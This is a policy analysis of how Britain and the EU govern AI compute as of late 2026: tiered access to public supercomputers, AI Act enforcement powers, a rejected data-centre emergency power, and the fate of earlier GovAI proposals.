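A government has the most freedom to set conditions on computers it pays for. In 2022, Heim and Anderljung of GovAI proposed "tiered access" to public compute, reasoning that it is scarce and officials have to choose between projects anyway. Officials would consider how well the researchers would foresee and prevent risks, as well as the project's scientific merit. Projects that received more compute would require more care from both the researchers and the government.

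The 2023 review asked for at least 3,000 top AI chips by that summer. Isambard-AI, part of Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), delivered nearly twice as many, two years late. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, handles most AIRR applications and publishes the criteria. The entry-level Gateway route requires only a quick check by an official (UKRI, 2025). The larger Innovator route, which closed to applicants in January 2026, required two expert reviewers (UKRI, 2025). The biggest allocations so far came through UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals.

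The table converts the largest allocation on each route into FLOP, assuming that the chips perform like H100s at 40% of their top speed.

| Route | GPU hours | Largest allocation in FLOP | Reviewers | Criterion on ethics or responsible research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | One official | No |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 2.2 × 10^23 | Two experts | Yes |
| Open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | Other applicants | Yes |

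Britain has adopted the basic structure of tiered access, since larger allocations get more review, but that review includes little on safety. Under the ethics criterion, applicants are asked to consider "ethical or responsible research and innovation" and explain how they will manage any issues. The criterion does not mention dangerous capabilities, and it is the same for 50,000 hours as for 1.4 million. Other applicants judge the answers, and they may know nothing about AI safety.

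This matters little for general-purpose models at present. The largest allocation is a fifth of the compute needed to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the open access call's entire budget of 8 million GPU hours would be just enough for one model at that threshold. Biology is a greater concern. Engineering biology was one of the call's priority areas, and a project could train a model as large as the protein model ESM3 with about 700,000 GPU hours. Even a Gateway allocation would be enough to train an early AlphaFold more than 100 times. A review based on a project's subject as well as its size would address this better.

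Some applicants have avoided the tiers. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university researchers to use Isambard-AI for work that included defence and national security. An independent panel judged applicants on ambition, experience and need for compute, but the published criteria included nothing on safety. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a similar route for start-ups, run by a government unit that also invests in them. Its four criteria are strategic relevance, a plan for growth, technical quality and need for compute. Start-ups must also undergo due diligence and obey the law, but neither requirement tests what their models might do.

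The government can enforce conditions. UKRI sets quotas on each project's use and reserves the right to pause access for urgent national needs. Demand is also high enough for the government to be selective. According to DSIT, applications for one UKRI cluster exceeded the available time by 350% in a single year.

### Models behind an interface

GovAI also proposed using public compute to host finished models, which outside researchers could query through an interface but not copy. Heim and Anderljung argued that the host could watch for misuse, for example by blocking a drug-discovery model from proposing molecules above a certain toxicity, and that researchers could examine models they could not run themselves. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a suitable machine cost over $199,000. The service could also have hosted models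 from private companies and public bodies, such as a system that tax officials use to look for fraud.

AIRR's published routes offer time on chips but no such service. The AI Security Institute tests companies' unreleased models, which meets part of the need, but it does so by agreement with the companies and for the government's own purposes. The United States went further in this respect. Its pilot for a national AI research resource can give researchers subsidised access to private companies' models, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of data and AI.

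Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about public compute in several countries. They found that most governments were considering conditions on its use. The most common conditions required users to publish their research openly or adopt a particular licence. Some programmes had safety requirements. Few demanded a share of the profits or restricted what users could sell. Davies and Vipra recommended that governments explore more such conditions, mainly because they feared that large technology companies would get most of the benefit of public spending.

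Conditions that require teams to publish their models' parameters can conflict with what GovAI wanted, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once its parameters are public. For most academic work, the benefits of openness outweigh this loss of control, because others can check the work and build on it. A funder could exempt models that fail a safety test, but AIRR has not published such a test.

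The EU has faced the same choice on a larger scale. A 2024 regulation with "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title opened the EU's public supercomputers to AI start-ups. Small allocations take days to obtain and large ones go through peer review, much as in Britain. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If the chips matched the H100, one gigafactory could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days and match the compute used in the largest known training run in about five months.

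The Commission's invitation to potential builders mostly covered practical matters like sites, electricity and finance. The aim was to increase Europe's capacity and reduce its dependence on others, and the early plans contained nothing like GovAI's stricter review for larger users. This omission is less serious than in Britain, because a company that trains a large model in a gigafactory and sells it in Europe has to follow the AI Act. But the Act does not cover models developed and used only for research, so academic use of public machines would still need its own conditions.

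### British law in late 2026

Britain has no law on frontier AI. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) listed ten gaps. For example, the government has no legal right to examine a model before release, too little control over training and over the use of unreleased models inside companies, and no power to halt a model's deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so companies may not report incidents or act on its warnings.

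Developers do not have to tell the British government about large training runs, although Whittlestone and colleagues proposed such a requirement in 2023. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory duties, and plans to examine how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety.

The UK government has been inconsistent about AI legislation. In October, Breese reported that the government was struggling to agree on which risks to address and how far the rules should go (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Four days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). But on 7 December, Constantin reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had told the BBC that a British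 AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026).

The UK's only legislation in this area is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, the bill tightens the rules on reporting cyber incidents and lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services. It also brings data centres under cyber regulation, starting at 1 megawatt for most commercial sites. A site that size could hold about 1,000 H100s. The regulator would learn who runs most of the sites that matter for AI, including many that satellites would miss. But it would ask about the sites' security and have no reason to ask what their customers are training.

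In October the government proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly. Smith argues that a foreign developer could become a critical supplier because a British energy company used its model, and that ministers could then inspect the developer, order tests and impose sanctions. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such wide powers. The objection is reasonable on either reading, because the scope of the powers will depend on rules that ministers write later. The duties do not depend on how much compute a developer uses under either interpretation.

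### The rejected off-switch

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a proposed amendment that would let a minister give directions to data-centre operators in an emergency, as a last resort. The emergencies it describes include large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Operators of data centres used for training would have to meet requirements in advance so that the power would work when needed.

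The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. It reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or another country developed a similar one, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a BBC report. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, so they had not ruled out all intervention.

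The government's argument is sound for a dangerous model that people can download or use from abroad. Britain has so few of the world's chips that it could not remove such a model by closing its own data centres. The argument is weaker if the immediate problem is in Britain, for example AI agents attacking a hospital from servers in Slough, because shutting down those servers might stop or at least slow the attack. The Cabinet Office warned in October that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for, and said officials were working out how to respond. They may conclude that they need some power over data centres, even if it is narrower than the one ControlAI proposed.

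### Enforcing the AI Act

The EU uses training compute to decide which developers have the strictest duties, but enforces those duties by controlling access to its market. A developer that trains its model outside the EU still has to comply if it wants European customers.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now:

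- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code;
- require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk;
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

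The largest fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there was little evidence of how well they work. The powers go well beyond anything in British law, and the right to examine a model comes close to the outside scrutiny that GovAI wanted. But they apply only to companies that provide models, so the Commission can't use them to shut down a data centre. It also depends on developers to declare their training compute accurately.

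### Do European rules travel?

EU rules might also change what companies do elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written for GovAI, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung described two ways this could happen. Companies might follow EU rules everywhere because making a separate European product costs too much, or other governments might copy the rules. They thought both were likely for at least parts of the AI Act.

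Rules about training should spread in the first way more easily than most rules. A company can add a warning label for European users alone, but it trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a risk assessment done for the EU covers the same model that Americans use. The exception is a company that delays its European release or does not release the model there.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* measured how often companies delayed or withheld models there, using 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU (about 41 models) and 7% in Britain (about 26), Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. Most of the delays due to regulation came from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Britain largely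 kept after leaving the EU. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. John Lidiard, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should still take the risk of such delays into account.

These results partly support Reynolds's warning that a British law could leave the country without access to new models. They show that companies sometimes hold models back because of European rules. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so it has less bargaining power. But the rules mostly responsible concern personal data, and a duty to report training runs would not require a company to change its model or its data. The study ended before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, however, and companies may become more cautious now that it can.

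Britain could also reduce the burden by working with the EU. *Looking Ahead* (2025), a report from Oxford's AIGI, recommends that the British institute and the Commission's AI Office coordinate on testing, so that they use the same measures and do not repeat each other's evaluations. They would share information about risks and incidents but keep some confidential or exploratory research separate. A developer could then prepare one set of evidence for both, although only the AI Office could compel it to do so.

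### Joint projects

Some researchers would go further and have allied governments develop frontier AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who helped write the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, proposes four institutions that all rely on governments' ability to track compute.

1. Each country would regulate developers according to how much compute they use. Developers would assess risks before a large training run, then improve their security, then accept reports on data-centre use and audits, and finally need approval to release a model.
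2. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that national rules were good enough.
3. Countries without approved rules would be unable to import advanced chips.
4. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project.

The third step would change the purpose of Dutch export licences, which now mainly limit one country's chip industry. Under Belfield's plan, any country could buy advanced chips if it regulated their use, so the controls would reward countries for safety. The controls would have to cover finished chips as well as chipmaking machines. The United States would also have to accept inspection of its own rules, and its recent policy gives little sign that it would.

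A joint project could give Europe a share in decisions about models it would struggle to build alone. It should also be fairly easy to verify, since Harack and colleagues thought states could already check agreements to pool resources. Belfield argues that an allied project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. But if partners had influence in proportion to their compute, the United States would have about 15 times as much as all of Europe. Chinese leaders might also see the project as an attempt to win a race and speed up their own work.

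Europe would have more to offer if it prepared first. Negele and colleagues, who include a researcher from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), call for a European preparedness plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Centre for Future Generations, which helped produce that study, wants special zones where companies can quickly get permission to build data centres, higher pay for AI experts in government, and AI-powered cyber defences for essential services. AIGI's *Why Europe's Efforts to Gain AI Autonomy Might Be Too Little* warns that Europe's efforts may also come too late. More data centres would increase Europe's influence only slowly. If the world's AI compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, Europe's must grow at the same rate just to keep its 5% share.

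### What became of the proposals

The researchers addressed their 2022 and 2023 proposals to the British government, but the EU has adopted more of those that bind private companies.

| Proposal | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| More public compute for academics (2022) | Adopted, through AIRR | Adopted, through shared supercomputers |
| Stricter review for larger users of public compute (2022) | Partly adopted: more review, but no specific safety test | Partly adopted: peer review and a general aim of trustworthy AI |
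| Public hosting of models for outside study (2022) | Dropped; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Dropped, but the Commission can demand access to evaluate a model |
| Work with allies on chip supply (2022) | Partly adopted: joint research | Partly adopted: joint research, and Dutch licences that serve other aims |
| Oversight of companies that increases with their compute (2022) | Dropped | Adopted, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP |
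| Reports of very large training runs (2023) | Dropped | Partly adopted: notification of models meant for the EU market |
| Possible licences for the largest training runs (2023) | Dropped | Dropped |
| Customer checks by compute providers (2023) | Dropped | Dropped |
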